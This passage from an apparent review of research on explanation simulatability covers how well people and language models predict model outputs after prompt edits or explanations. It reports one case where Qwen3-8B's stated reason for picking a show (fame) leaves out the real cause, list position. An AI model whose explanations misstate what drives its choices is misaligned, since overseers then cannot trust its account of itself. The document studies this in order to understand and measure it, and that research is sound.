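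The type of edit affected people's accuracy far more than the explanation did. When an edit added background facts or changed a word such as "all" to "some", people correctly predicted GPT-4's answer 76% to 82% of the time even without an explanation, often by assuming that it would give the same answer again. When an edit reversed an assumption in the question, they were right 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

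Participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, but could mislead when it contained a persuasive detail irrelevant to that question. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this comment to illustrate how people abandoned correct predictions after reading an explanation.

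Language models gained far more from the explanations than people did. Averaged over explanations from three models, including GPT-4, accuracy rose by about 31 points for a weaker simulator and 15 points for a stronger one. On the questions people also answered, the model simulator agreed with them only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. With two possible answers, that is not much better than chance, so the models' gains are poor evidence about people.

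### Explanations that mislead strong simulators

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for prompt edits that change a language model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 of 30 responses, and renaming them "upper" and "lower" reduced the errors to about 57% of responses.

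These edits come close to what people want from a boundary example. Anyone who reads code can see the change, and several edits together support a general rule, that names suggesting limits mislead the model. Such edits can also reveal causes that the model's written reasoning leaves out. When Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14, it gave fame as its reason for picking *Phineas and Ferb*, but it picked the show in 30 of 30 responses when the title came first in the list and in only 4 of 30 when the title came last.

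Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own behaviour by naming its causes and the edits that would demonstrate them. Five other models, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, read the original exchange and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Explanations written before the training did not improve these predictions, while those written afterwards helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate.

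The likely reason is that the trained models named specific edits with confidence and were often wrong. A strong simulator could already predict well from the exchange alone, so following bad advice could worsen its predictions more. No people took part in the study, so it doesn't test whether weak and strong simulators resemble human novices and experts. The result may also depend on the task. Karvonen and colleagues note that self-explanations did help simulators in an earlier study by Mayne and others, which used decisions about tables of data.

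Training a model to answer the prediction question with a direct yes or no worked better. Both models then predicted how edits would affect their own behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same exchange. In a separate experiment, a second model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did. The skill therefore seems to come from examples of the model's behaviour, which an outsider could also study, rather than from private access to its own workings.

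### Predicting a model by doing its task

A simulator can also score well without learning anything about the model. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave language models a description of a text-classification task and the names of the classes, but no explanations and none of the classifier's answers. These simulators still predicted the classifier's output more than 70% of the time on several data sets. The classifier was wrong on half of the test inputs, so always giving the correct label would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, a simulator had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

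Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly. For a classifier that sorted biographies by occupation, one explanation method described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another used words such as "scholarship" and "professor". On a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, simulators scored 71.2% with either description. Poché and colleagues suspect that simulators mostly solve the task themselves, but don't claim that simulators ignore the explanations altogether.

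They also tried hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 1", so that a simulator could not simply do the task itself. A trivial explanation that revealed which label stood for which class then scored higher than every real method, even though it contained nothing about how the classifier works.

People might take the same shortcut. In Hase and Bansal's forward tests, participants correctly predicted the network's output 69.7% of the time before they saw any explanation, although answering with the correct labels would have scored only 50%. They may have learned about the network from the 16 examples, or they may have misread the same reviews that it did. The study didn't collect predictions before showing the first examples, which would have helped to separate these possibilities.
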